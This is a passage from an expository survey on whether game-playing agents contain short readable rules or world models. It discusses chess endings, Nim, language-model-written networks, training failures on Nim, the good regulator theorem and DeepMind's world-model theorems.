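Other researchers have tried to learn readable rules for positions with any number of pieces. No tablebase covers all such positions, so the researchers judge the rules with a chess engine or records of human games. Two papers on this appeared as preprints in October 2026, but both seem to be older. One has a 2022 copyright notice, and the other discusses no work later than 2023, so they are weak evidence of what the latest methods can do.

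In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) adapted seven patterns learned by a 1992 program called PAL, including the fork, the pin and the skewer, so that each one recommends moves. The fork, for example, recommends moving a piece to where it attacks the enemy king and another piece.

They tested the patterns on 325,830 positions from 5,000 online games. For each recommended move, they measured its error, which is the difference between an engine's scores for that move and for the best move. A pattern could recommend up to three moves, m₁, m₂ and m₃. Its divergence was the average, over all positions where it applied, of

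error(m₁) / log₂ 2 + error(m₂) / log₂ 3 + error(m₃) / log₂ 4

so later recommendations counted for less. When the strong engine Stockfish did the scoring, all seven patterns had a higher divergence than a player choosing legal moves at random. The random player's figure was 328, the discovered check came closest with 339, and the fork had 676. The result was different with Maia, an engine trained to play like a human, in a version set to beginner's level. By its scores, five of the seven patterns did better than random moves. Krishnan and Martens concluded that the patterns resemble the play of a beginner.

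The comparison with random moves is not quite fair. The random player's average covers every position, while the fork's average covers only positions where a fork is available, and mistakes may do more damage there. Both engines also looked only one move ahead. Even so, the fork shows why following a readable rule can lead to bad moves. A player who always forks when possible will do so even when the opponent can simply capture the forking piece, whereas a good player recognises the pattern and then calculates whether it works.

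Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, had a program learn logical rules from 1,297 moves by beginners. The program looked for rules that recommend as many of the beginners' moves as possible and as few others as possible. On 100 further examples, the rules matched beginners' play more closely than random moves did, as measured by Stockfish's scores. Beating random moves is a low standard, and Krishnan and colleagues left for future work the question of whether people can understand the rules and play better with them.

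### Why successes count for more than failures

If a set of rules passes every test, the ending has an explanation at least that short. Researchers have found such rules for rook against a lone king, for king and pawn against king, and for the pawn on a7 against a rook. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that no short explanation exists, because the researchers may have chosen the wrong questions or stopped too soon. Masters had declared the ending with the pawn on a7 impossible to explain before Shapiro produced a complete set of rules for it. Bratko's two failures with rook against knight may have been due to his notation, as Niblett believed.

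The concepts in Shapiro's rules came from people rather than a tablebase. His experts supplied the subproblems and, for the ending with the pawn on a7, the results of the examples, because he had no table for that ending at first. He later checked the rules against an exhaustive table. A different set of questions might have described the same results equally well.

Failures to find short rules for an ending would be stronger evidence if different methods failed in the same way. If several methods, each with a wide choice of questions about the position, could describe an ending exactly only with rules almost as large as its table, that would be a good reason to think the ending has no short explanation, at least in terms of those questions. To compare the rules with the table, researchers need a measure of rule size that includes the knowledge built into the questions.

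## How short a description of perfect play can be

The description length of perfect play is the size of the shortest set of instructions that gives a right move in every position. The measure must also limit how much work the player does before each move, or it would not separate a usable rule from a restatement of the rules of the game.

Garrido Merchán defines a measure with such a limit. It is the number of gates, or elementary operations, in the smallest neural network that picks a right move in every position in a single pass from input to output, with no search. The count includes the gates that encode knowledge about the game, whereas the sizes of Shapiro's decision trees left out the programs that answered their questions. Nobody can observe the smallest network directly, and a network that someone has built shows only that the minimum is no larger.

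### Nim and Wythoff's game

Nim is a game with several piles of counters. A player removes any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published a complete rule for it in 1901. The player writes each pile in binary and checks, column by column, whether the number of 1s is odd. The result is the exclusive-or of the piles, also known as the nim-sum. For piles of 3, 4 and 6 it is 1:

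| | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A position is lost for the player to move exactly when the exclusive-or is 0, so the player should leave the opponent with 0. Here that means changing the last binary digit of one pile. Changing it in 4 or 6 would give 5 or 7, and players cannot add counters. The only winning move is to reduce 3 to 2.

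The rule works because every move changes exactly one pile. If the exclusive-or is 0, any move makes at least one column odd. If it is not 0, some pile has a 1 in the leftmost odd column, and the player can make every column even by changing digits in that pile. The leftmost changed digit goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal. With 20 piles of up to 15 counters, Nim has more than 10²⁴ positions, but a person can find a winning move by hand.

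Wythoff's game has two piles, and a player may take any number of counters from one pile or the same number from both. The lost positions are the pairs

(⌊nφ⌋, ⌊nφ²⌋) for n = 0, 1, 2, …

where φ is the golden ratio, (1 + √5)/2 or about 1.618, and the brackets mean rounding down. The first pairs are (0, 0), (1, 2), (3, 5), (4, 7) and (6, 10). From piles of 6 and 8, a player wins by taking three from each and leaving 3 and 5.

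This rule is also short, but it needs φ, whose decimals never end or repeat. A player who used 13/8 instead would get the right pairs up to n = 7. At n = 8 the smaller pile should be 12, but 13/8 gives 13. A closer fraction would work for longer but would also eventually fail. No fixed-size circuit built from the gates Garrido Merchán allows computes ⌊nφ⌋ for every n, so the network he reports for Wythoff's game uses a table.

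### Networks with hand-written weights

In a preprint dated November 2026, Garrido Merchán reports on game-playing networks built without training. A language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, wrote their weights from the rules of the games. Garrido Merchán then checked the networks against exact results computed by separate programs, covering every reachable position in six of the ten games.

The networks use only a few kinds of gate. Their inputs are 0 or 1, and the function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. This gate outputs 1 only if all k conditions hold:

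ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k − (k − 1))

Two ReLU units are enough for the exclusive-or of two digits:

XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

A network can follow general rules in most positions and look up the exceptions. It scores each candidate move by adding up weighted conditions, with much larger weights on the more important ones. Each exception is stored in an exact-match gate, which outputs 1 for a single position and 0 for all others. These gates can have large enough weights to override the general rules.

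Two propositions in the preprint concern the size of an exact network. Proposition 2 covers impartial games, in which both players have the same moves available, as in Nim. If, for each move, a small circuit can compute whether the move leaves the opponent in a lost position, then a perfect player needs roughly one such circuit per move, however many positions there are. The Nim network, for three piles of up to seven counters, scores 24 candidate moves and uses no lookup table. Larger piles would require more digits and more candidate moves, but the number of positions would grow much faster.

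Proposition 3 concerns networks that combine general rules with a table, which must list every position where the rules give the wrong move. A fixed list of yes-or-no conditions can sort positions into only a limited number of groups, and the rules treat all positions in a group alike. If the right move keeps varying within the groups as the game gets larger, the table has to keep growing. Shapiro met the same difficulty when two positions had identical answers to all his questions but different results.

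The table below shows the number of stored exceptions in each network that Garrido Merchán could compare with a full set of positions. For the chess endings, it shows instead the size of a complete tablebase, the only exact version anyone built. The last column shows the length of the tactic that decides the game or, for the chess endings, of the longest forced mate.

| Game | Positions | Stored entries | Entries per thousand positions | Moves in the deciding tactic |
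|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles | 512 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Connect Four, 4 × 5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 | 17.7 | 2 |
| Othello, 4 × 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 | 47.3 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 | 135.8 | 2 |
| Wythoff's game, piles up to 7 | 64 | 57 | 890 | 1 |
| King and rook against king | 175,168 | one per position | 1,000 | 16 |
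| King and queen against king | 144,508 | one per position | 1,000 | 10 |

A larger game does not always need a larger share of exceptions. The small Connect Four board has 23 times as many positions as tic-tac-toe, but a player can decide most of them by looking for an immediate win or threat. Dots and Boxes is smaller but needs more exceptions, because completing a box is usually right but occasionally a mistake.

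The figure for Wythoff's game is not very informative about the game itself. The preprint describes the table's entries as the lost positions, but there are only seven of those, and the 57 entries it counts match the number of won positions. For piles up to 7, a circuit could find all the lost positions by multiplying by 13/8, without a table. Larger piles would need a more accurate fraction, but its length would grow only with the number of digits in the pile sizes. Proposition 3 rules out a fixed set of conditions that works for piles of every size, but not a circuit that grows slowly and stays far smaller than the table.

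The other figures are also upper bounds. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, wrote its own networks from the same instructions and needed 367 entries for Dots and Boxes instead of 556, because it chose better general rules. Someone else might find even better ones.

### Good single moves and failed mates

The two chess networks by Claude Sonnet 5 scored moves by conditions such as giving mate, avoiding stalemate and shrinking the area open to the enemy king, and had no tables. Both always chose legal moves. When mate in one was available, the rook network played it in 84.9 per cent of positions and the queen network in 100 per cent.

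Garrido Merchán then had each network play 3,000 full games against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. The rook network checkmated its opponent in 0.57 per cent of its games and the queen network in 9.13 per cent. The rook network lost its rook for nothing in more than half of its games. The queen network never lost its queen, but it usually moved without making progress until the game reached the move limit.

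In a check of every position, the rook network brought mate closer with 7 per cent of its moves and the queen network with 39 per cent. Only distance-optimal moves pass this test, so a person who wins slowly would often fail it. But the networks did not win these games even slowly. They could identify a good final move but could not work towards it over ten or more turns.

The preprint also gives success rates of 8.66 and 29.16 per cent for the same two endings, using networks that Claude Opus 5 wrote. These are the shares of all legal positions from which the network forces mate against every possible defence, while the 0.57 and 9.13 per cent are success rates in simulated games played by Claude Sonnet 5's networks. Because the two pairs measure different things, neither corrects the other, and the difference between them does not show how much better one model's networks are. The choice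 of opponent alone can change such numbers greatly. Against one defender, Claude Opus 5's networks won 61.79 and 54.41 per cent of the time.

Claude Opus 5 also wrote a version of each network that replaced the general conditions with a tablebase of distances to mate, computed beforehand by retrograde analysis. These networks force mate from every legal position, in at most 16 moves with the rook and 10 with the queen, which are the exact maximums. An ordinary feed-forward network can therefore play perfectly by look-up, and the failures of the other versions show only that the models did not find a compact set of conditions for perfect play.

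Garrido Merchán concludes that the length of the description did not predict which networks would fail, but the length of the deciding tactic did. The Wythoff network consisted almost entirely of a table and played perfectly, while the two failures came in the only games with plans of ten moves or more. But the comparison is uneven because the networks that succeeded on the small boards had tables for their exceptions, and the chess networks that failed had none. With a complete table, the chess networks succeeded too. Both failures were also in three-piece chess endings, and two cases are too few to separate the effect of plan length from other differences between those endings and the other games.

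At least one of the two endings has a short description of perfect play if the player may search. Bratko's provably correct strategy for king and rook against king consists of readable goals and a program that searches for moves to achieve them. The figure of 1,000 entries per thousand positions therefore depends on requiring the network to answer in a single pass, without search.

The preprint's results on full-sized boards also suggest that search can make up for missing knowledge. Claude Sonnet 5's networks for standard Connect Four and Othello won most games against an opponent that moved at random, but lost all 1,600 games against programs that searched four and three moves ahead with simple hand-written evaluations. Claude Opus 5's networks won about 27 per cent of Connect Four games and 33 per cent of Othello games against searches four moves deep.

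### What is known about chess on larger boards

In "Computing a Perfect Strategy for n × n Chess Requires Time Exponential in n" (1981), Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein generalised chess to boards of every size, with more pieces on larger boards but still one king per side. They proved that, in the worst case, the time needed to decide who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board, so no method as quick as Bouton's can work for all these boards.

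The theorem describes how the work grows as boards get larger, so it does not apply to the 8 by 8 board alone. That board has a finite number of positions, which a table could in principle list, and it might also have a short and fast rule. The theorem gives some reason to doubt that such a rule exists, because it would have to depend on something special about that size or about the positions that arise from the normal starting arrangement.

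The theorem does not rule out a short description of perfect play. A program that contains the rules and searches exhaustively is short for every board size, but it is far too slow to be practical. The theorem also does not rule out a fairly small network for each board size, because each network could have its own weights, with no common method for finding them. Most complexity theorists would be surprised if such networks existed, but nobody has proved that they do not.

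The theorem does not apply to endings with a fixed number of pieces. With three pieces, doubling the width of the board multiplies the number of arrangements by about 64, since each piece has four times as many squares. The number grows quickly but not exponentially, and retrograde analysis can still handle it. The proof also requires games that can last extremely long, so it would fail under a version of the fifty-move rule whose limit grew only moderately with the size of the board.

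A game can be as simple to state as Nim and still have no known fast rule for perfect play. Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy proved that every position in a finite impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim pile of some size, provided that the last player to move wins, but finding that size can be hard. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, mention that the impartial games Node Kayles and Geography are PSPACE-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method for them and most theorists believe none exists.

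### More positions than parameters

A network of ordinary size cannot hold the larger tablebases entry by entry. The seven-piece tables cover some 500 trillion positions. A result of win, draw or loss takes about 1.6 bits, so listing every result takes about 800 trillion bits. A network with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set in training, holds 16 billion bits if each parameter is stored in 16 bits. That is about 50,000 times too few. A network with a trillion parameters would still be about 50 times too small.

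Chess has too many positions for a network to store a separate entry for each. Perfect play may still be possible, because the results follow from the rules of chess and are far from random, so a table of them can be compressed. If it compresses enough, a network could in principle reproduce it exactly. Otherwise the network must get some positions wrong, as trained chess networks do.

Tablebase files already compress well. But even a 7-terabyte file, a tenth of what Regan estimated for the seven-piece tables, would be 3,500 times the size of the 2-gigabyte, billion-parameter network. To play seven-piece endings perfectly, the network would need to use regularities that the file formats miss, or do part of the computation for each position as it comes up.

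Those regularities need not be recognisable to people. A compression program can save space by replacing common strings of results with shorter codes. This works because neighbouring entries in the file tend to be similar, but the codes do not stand for pins or passed pawns. A network might likewise choose good moves by combining thousands of weak statistical patterns. The shortage of space is therefore evidence that a strong network generalises across positions, but not that it uses human strategic concepts.

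The argument also doesn't apply to small endings. Claude Sonnet 5's rook network had about 2.4 million parameters for 175,168 positions, or 13 per position. A trained network of that size could memorise the whole ending. To find out whether it had, a researcher would have to look inside it or test it on positions left out of training.

### How training can miss a short rule

Even if a game has a short, readable rule for perfect play, a network trained on the game may not learn it. Zhou and Riis used an AlphaZero-style method to train networks to play Nim. One part of each network proposed moves, and another estimated who was winning. The five-pile game started with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The six-pile game added a pile of 11, and the seven-pile game added piles of 11 and 13.

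With five piles, the network classified about 90 per cent of positions correctly after 500 rounds of training. With six, it classified slightly more than 60 per cent correctly. With seven, its accuracy was about the same as chance, and its choice of moves was nearly as poor as random play. The seven-pile game has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess. Its starting position has three winning moves, and the search had not settled on any of them after four million simulated lines of play.

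The five-pile network had serious gaps too. Zhou and Riis give the position 1, 3, 5, 5, 9. A player who knows the rule can ignore the two fives, because they cancel out. The exclusive-or of 1 and 3 is 2, so the winning move is to reduce 9 to 2. The network gave a probability of 97.4 per cent to reducing 9 to 1, which loses. More search made things worse, because almost all of it went to moves the network had already rated highly. Yet from the starting position, which occurred in every training game, the network gave 97.9 per cent to the winning move.

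To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the network with two look-up tables, one for moves and one for results, and repeated the five-pile training. The tables gave the right move about twice as often as the network had, but were no more accurate about who was winning. Memorising each position separately produced better moves than generalising with the network, even though the game has a rule that takes one sentence to state.

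They blame parity, whether a count is odd or even, which the exclusive-or computes for every column. A small change in the position can reverse it, and seeing most of the piles gives no hint of it. In chess, by contrast, part of the board usually gives some idea of who is better. They also trained the same kind of network on a variant in which each player owns certain piles and can take counters only from those. The network learned to play it within ten rounds. This is weaker evidence for their explanation than it seems, because the right policy in the variant is always to take one counter, so the game lacks much more than parity.

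Zhou and Riis used one fairly small type of network, an LSTM, which reads the position piece by piece and carries a memory forward, and they did not try newer variants of the training method. They do not claim that AlphaZero-style training can never master Nim. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the work (Queen Mary University of London, *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws*, 2026).

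*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that even ideal training could not make some networks of reasonable size play Nim perfectly with every number of piles. These networks have a fixed number of layers, and their weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited range. They can do no more than a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity for inputs of every length unless the number of gates grows enormously, and perfect Nim play requires computing parity. The hand-written Nim network is consistent with this result because it handles only three piles.

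This theorem does not explain why the earlier experiment failed. An LSTM performs more steps on a longer input, and Riis shows that a network with memory can compute the exclusive-or by updating a running total as it reads each pile. The network could therefore have represented the rule, but it failed to learn it from its own games. Riis says that his results concern what a network can compute, and that finding what causes failures in ordinary training would take separate experiments.

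He also shows that giving a network the previous position can make the task much easier. Suppose a player has just left piles of 2, 4 and 6, whose exclusive-or is 0, and the opponent reduces 6 to 3. The exclusive-or of 6 and 3 is 5. To cancel that change, the player takes the exclusive-or of 5 and the pile of 4, which is 1, and reduces 4 to 1. This leaves 2, 1 and 3, whose exclusive-or is again 0. A network given the previous position can therefore work from the change in one pile, without combining all the piles.

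Riis tested this with 20 piles and a million examples of correct replies. A network that saw only the current position did badly, while one that also saw the previous position learned to return the exclusive-or to 0. The second network's rule is short, but it is correct only if the previous exclusive-or was 0. If it started from an arbitrary position, the network could lose a winnable game. It learned from correct answers, and Riis has not shown that it would discover the rule by playing against itself.

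Large language models do much better at Nim. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) tested models against an optimal opponent, and the strongest ones played perfectly or nearly so, even when the researchers disguised the rules. Bouton's rule probably appears many times in these models' training data, and most recognised the disguised game. Under one disguise, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim in only 75.7 and 71.3 per cent of their reasoning summaries, respectively, but still played almost perfectly. In the remaining cases, they may have worked out the rule themselves or used it without naming the game.

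## What theorems say a capable agent must contain

Studying a single network, whether built by hand or trained, shows only what that one player contains. Several theorems are meant to show that any system good enough at controlling its surroundings must contain a model of those surroundings. If such a theorem covered perfect players, researchers would know that a strong chess network contained a model before looking for one.

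### The good regulator theorem

The best-known theorem of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that good control requires a model, and concluded that a living brain must learn by forming models of its environment. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims, according to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024).

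A regulator is anything that responds to a system in order to control the outcome. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a hunter shoots at a passing pheasant. The system includes the bird's flight, the regulator is the hunter's brain, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. A regulator counts as optimal if the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy:

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

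Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum covers all outcomes. The entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, so a hunter who always missed would score as well as one who always hit.

The proof considers a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in different ways that lead to different outcomes. This regulator is not optimal, because it could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the response that leads to the more common outcome. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome. Its response is then a function of the state, and Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators have no such function, but describe them as "unnecessarily complex".

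A constant function satisfies the theorem. Suppose a lamp may be on or off, and the regulator can press an "off" button or do nothing. If it always presses the button, the room always ends up dark, so the entropy is zero and the regulator is optimal. Its response is a function of the lamp's state, but the response never varies, so it carries no information about the lamp. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and does not accept a fixed response to each state as meaningful evidence of a model.

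Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator would also count as a model if it just copied the state as its response. The original proof assumes that the regulator receives the state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth's first fix gives it a different input from which it could work out the state. The revised proof shows that every optimal regulator without needless randomness behaves as if it reconstructs the state and responds to that, but not that it actually does so.

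A chart that lists one move for each pile of counters is a model in Conant and Ashby's sense because it is a function of the pile. The same is true of any other look-up policy, so their definition cannot distinguish a player that uses a rule from one that uses a table.

Artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, take these systems as a sign that the 1970 theorem does not extend easily beyond its original setting. They prove instead that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment. Because the observer supplies the interpretation, researchers cannot infer from this result what they would find inside the agent.

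### Wentworth's version with a memory

Wentworth also proves a stronger version, in which the regulator does have to hold a model. It receives information in two rounds and has to store what it needs from the first until the second arrives. The theorem requires four conditions:

1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator decides only after the last.
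3. The regulator stores as little information as it can without making worse decisions.
4. The later information can set many different tasks. If two pieces of early information imply different probabilities for the state of the system, at least one possible task must call for different decisions.

Under these conditions, the stored information must be equivalent to the probability distribution of the system's state, given the information the regulator received in the first round. A regulator that stored less could not distinguish two cases that some task requires it to separate, and storing more would break the third condition.

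The counter game shows why the range of tasks matters. Suppose a player looks at a pile, writes a note, and goes to another room, where someone announces the limit on how many counters a player may take per turn. If the limit is always two, the player only needs to write "take one" or "take two". If it could be any number, the player must write down the exact size of the pile. Whenever the limit is at least as large as the pile, the only winning move is to take everything, so a player who confused two sizes would lose some winnable games.

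So if the limit is unpredictable, the shortest adequate note is a state representation. The note need not include a transition model, and Wentworth's theorem does not imply one.

A tablebase player sees the whole board at every turn, so it has nothing to remember and the theorem does not apply. A network that reads a game one move at a time and carries a memory forward, like the LSTM that Zhou and Riis trained on Nim, comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because it has to remember enough about past moves to handle whatever comes next. But ordinary training does not force a network to store only the minimum or to play optimally. A transformer, the design behind most language models, can also look back at the full list of moves each time, so it has less need to summarise them. The theorem gives a reason to look for a state representation in such networks but does not guarantee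 that one exists.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a theorem about transition models. Their agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of simple goals, and its depth, n, is the number of them. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot could meet its goal either by repairing a machine step by step or by going to alert an engineer.

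The agent need not be perfect. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance for that goal. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54 per cent of the time.

The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and at least two actions. The probabilities of moving between states must not change over time, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

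Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. According to Theorem 1, an observer who sees only which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ whose error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with probability 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle goals of depth 51, the error bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1, so the estimated probability must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the depth to 201 halves the bound to 0.05. The bound would double for an agent that achieved only a quarter of the best possible success rate, but greater depth could offset this. The theorem applies however the agent was built or trained.

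### Working out the probabilities from choices

To estimate the probability, the observer asks the agent to choose between two incompatible goals. Both involve trying the action 25 times in the chosen state and returning to that state after each attempt. Each goal has a depth of 51, because every attempt takes two sub-goals and the agent's opening action adds one more.

An observer gives the agent a choice of two goals. The agent can start with action *a* and then reach the chosen next state at most k times, or start with action *b* and then reach that state more than k times. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first action shows which goal that is. The observer repeats the test with larger values of k until the agent switches from *b* to *a*.

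If the true probability is 0.5, an optimal agent chooses *b* when k is 11, because more than 11 successes in 25 attempts are more likely than not. When k is 12 the two goals are equally likely, and when k is 13 the agent chooses *a*, so it switches at 12 or 13. Dividing the switch point by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52, which is much closer to the true value than the bound guarantees. An agent with a failure rate of one half could switch anywhere from 11 to 14, giving estimates from 0.44 to 0.56.

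If an action always has the same result, as in a puzzle with fixed rules, the bound is zero and the observer recovers the transition exactly. An agent with any failure rate below 1 can't choose an impossible goal over an achievable one.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of random behaviour, from 500 to 10,000 steps. With goals of depth 50, the mean error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates, but the error still fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

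These errors are less impressive than they look. For each action in each state, the probabilities of moving to the 20 states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. If the mean error includes impossible transitions, guessing zero every time would give an error of only 0.05. The agents also planned with explicit models learned from experience. The method had no access to those models, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but it does not test whether an agent built without a model would contain one.

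### Short-sighted agents

Theorem 2 covers short-sighted agents, which must achieve their goals with their next action. Suppose an agent must light a lamp with a single button press, and every button has the same chance of working. Any button is optimal, whether that chance is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so the agent's choice reveals nothing about the chance. Richens and colleagues use this kind of case to prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices cannot be used to narrow down the transition probabilities. They conclude that an agent needs a world model only for goals that take several steps.

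Theorem 1 does not show that an agent uses its model, for example to plan. The information is in the agent's policy, meaning its choices for all goals taken together. To answer any one of the observer's questions, the agent only needs to know which of two goals it is more likely to achieve. A researcher who examined a network's activations while it answered a single question might therefore find no transition probabilities there, even though the full set of answers determines them all.

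### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise an agent could answer every question by tossing a coin, which would give it at least half the best possible chance of success, and the observer would learn nothing from its answers. The bound is also looser, at about 0.18 instead of 0.1 for a probability of 0.5, 25 attempts and no failures.

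In the extension to hidden states, an observer can recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals still refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After its opening action, the agent can move at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and has no deadline. It only has to get right which goal is likelier. If the goals referred only to what the agent could see, an optimal agent might not need the probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for taking too long.

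Cifuentes also shows that an agent's answers to much simpler questions can reveal its environment. The original goals allow successes and failures in any order, so a question about 25 attempts covers all 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sequences. Cifuentes uses questions with only two sequences, such as one success or two failures in a row. If a perfect agent chooses to try for the success, P ≥ (1 − P)², so P is at least 0.38. Further questions of this kind narrow the range.

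### Why the theorem does not cover a tablebase

A tablebase player does not meet several of the theorem's conditions. Its only goal is to get the best result. It also faces an opponent, while the theorem covers a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities. If the opponent always chose replies with the same probabilities, an observer could treat the replies as part of the environment, but the recovered transitions would then mix the rules of chess with the opponent's habits. Players also cannot return to some positions, because captures and pawn moves cannot be undone, and the game ends at checkmate.

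Even the 549-move tablebase win has a depth of only 1, and Theorem 1 gives no useful bound at that depth. Depth is the number of sub-goals, not the number of moves, and "eventually give mate" is a single sub-goal.

The counter game shows that perfect play towards one goal need not determine the transitions. Suppose button A removes one counter, button B removes two, and a chart lists the winning button for each pile. If the rules change so that A removes four counters from a pile of five, pressing A there leaves 1 instead of 4. The opponent wins from either, so B is still the only winning button and the chart stays the same. A player who follows it plays perfectly under both sets of rules, so nobody could work out from the chart what A does to a pile of five.

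A different goal would reveal the change. If there were five counters and the player was asked to leave exactly one, it would press A under the new rules. This is why Richens and colleagues need an agent that can pursue many goals.

A look-up table could also meet that requirement. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. A table could hold 25 answers for each combination, which makes 50,000 entries, plus another 400 for how to get from any state to any other. With this table, the agent could answer the observer's questions perfectly and carry out the chosen goals, and the observer could recover every transition probability to within the theorem's bound.

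That table would contain a world model in the theorem's sense, but a person who opened it would see only a long list of actions. The theorem concerns what an observer can calculate from the system's behaviour, and does not require the system to store the model in a readable form. In a game, the recovered model would consist of the rules. It would show where each move leads but not why a move is good, so it need not contain strategic concepts.

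A network trained only to win at chess has the same single goal as a tablebase, so Theorem 1 does not guarantee that it has a transition model. The theorem is more relevant to systems that can follow many different instructions, if they do so reliably enough.

### Models that keep only what matters for winning

A player trained for one goal can have a model that leaves out much of the environment. Zhu points out that a world model only needs to capture what is useful for prediction and decisions. DeepMind's MuZero, which learned chess without being given a simulator of the rules, was built on this idea.

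MuZero has three learned parts. One turns the board into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a move and calculates the next hidden state. The third uses a hidden state to predict who will win and which moves the search will favour. Training adjusts all three together so that predictions several moves ahead match the search's choices and the game's result. Training does not require the hidden state to record where every piece stands. MuZero nevertheless played chess about as well as AlphaZero, which was given the rules.

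Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave a formal account of such models in "The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" (2020). For a policy π and a function v that gives each state a number, they calculate

(T_π v)(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, p gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The result is the expected reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. For a given set of policies and a given set of functions, a model with its own r and p is value equivalent to the environment if it produces the same result as the environment for every state and every policy and function in those sets.

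Value equivalence is easy to achieve for a small set of policies and functions, because errors that don't affect the chosen values don't count. Fewer models qualify as the sets grow, and once they include every policy and every function, only a model with the environment's true rewards and transition probabilities does. Similarly, Richens and colleagues show that competence at many goals is enough to determine the transition probabilities, though competence at one goal may not be.

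The take-one-or-two game has a value-equivalent model with three states, the remainders 0, 1 and 2 after dividing the pile by three. Taking one counter from remainder 2 leaves remainder 1, and taking two from remainder 1 leaves remainder 2. The model correctly predicts whether each legal move leaves the opponent in a won or a lost pile. But it cannot distinguish 4 counters from 7, or rule out taking two from a pile of one. If it also had to predict how many moves were left, it would need the exact size of the pile, because the remainder and the number of moves together determine that size.

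The three-state model supports perfect play, and a researcher who looked inside it could find whether the number of counters is a multiple of three, but not the number itself. A person would use the same concept to choose a move. In chess, the information that a model needs for perfect play may not match the concepts people use.

The same reasoning applies to language models trained on written records of chess games. Such a model is trained to predict the next move, so training does not directly push it to track details that do not affect its predictions. It might still encode them by accident, because it has generalised too broadly or because training has not yet removed useless information. Researchers have used probes to recover most of the board from such networks, with some errors. An error about a pawn that has no bearing on the next move might barely affect the network's predictions.

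This does not mean that a chess network could ignore most of the board throughout a game. A pawn that is irrelevant during a mating attack may decide the endgame thirty moves later, and the network then needs to locate it to predict moves. A model trained to imitate people also has to predict their mistakes, so it may need details that a model trained only to win could drop. If a probe fails to find some feature of the position, the network may have no model of the game, or it may have one that omits the feature because training never made it useful.

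## How close trained networks come to perfect play, and how they generalise

The tablebase argument concerns perfect players, but the networks whose internals researchers study are not perfect. We can see this without a tablebase, because a perfect program would get the same result in every game against itself. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when AlphaZero-style programs play themselves, White wins some games and Black wins others.

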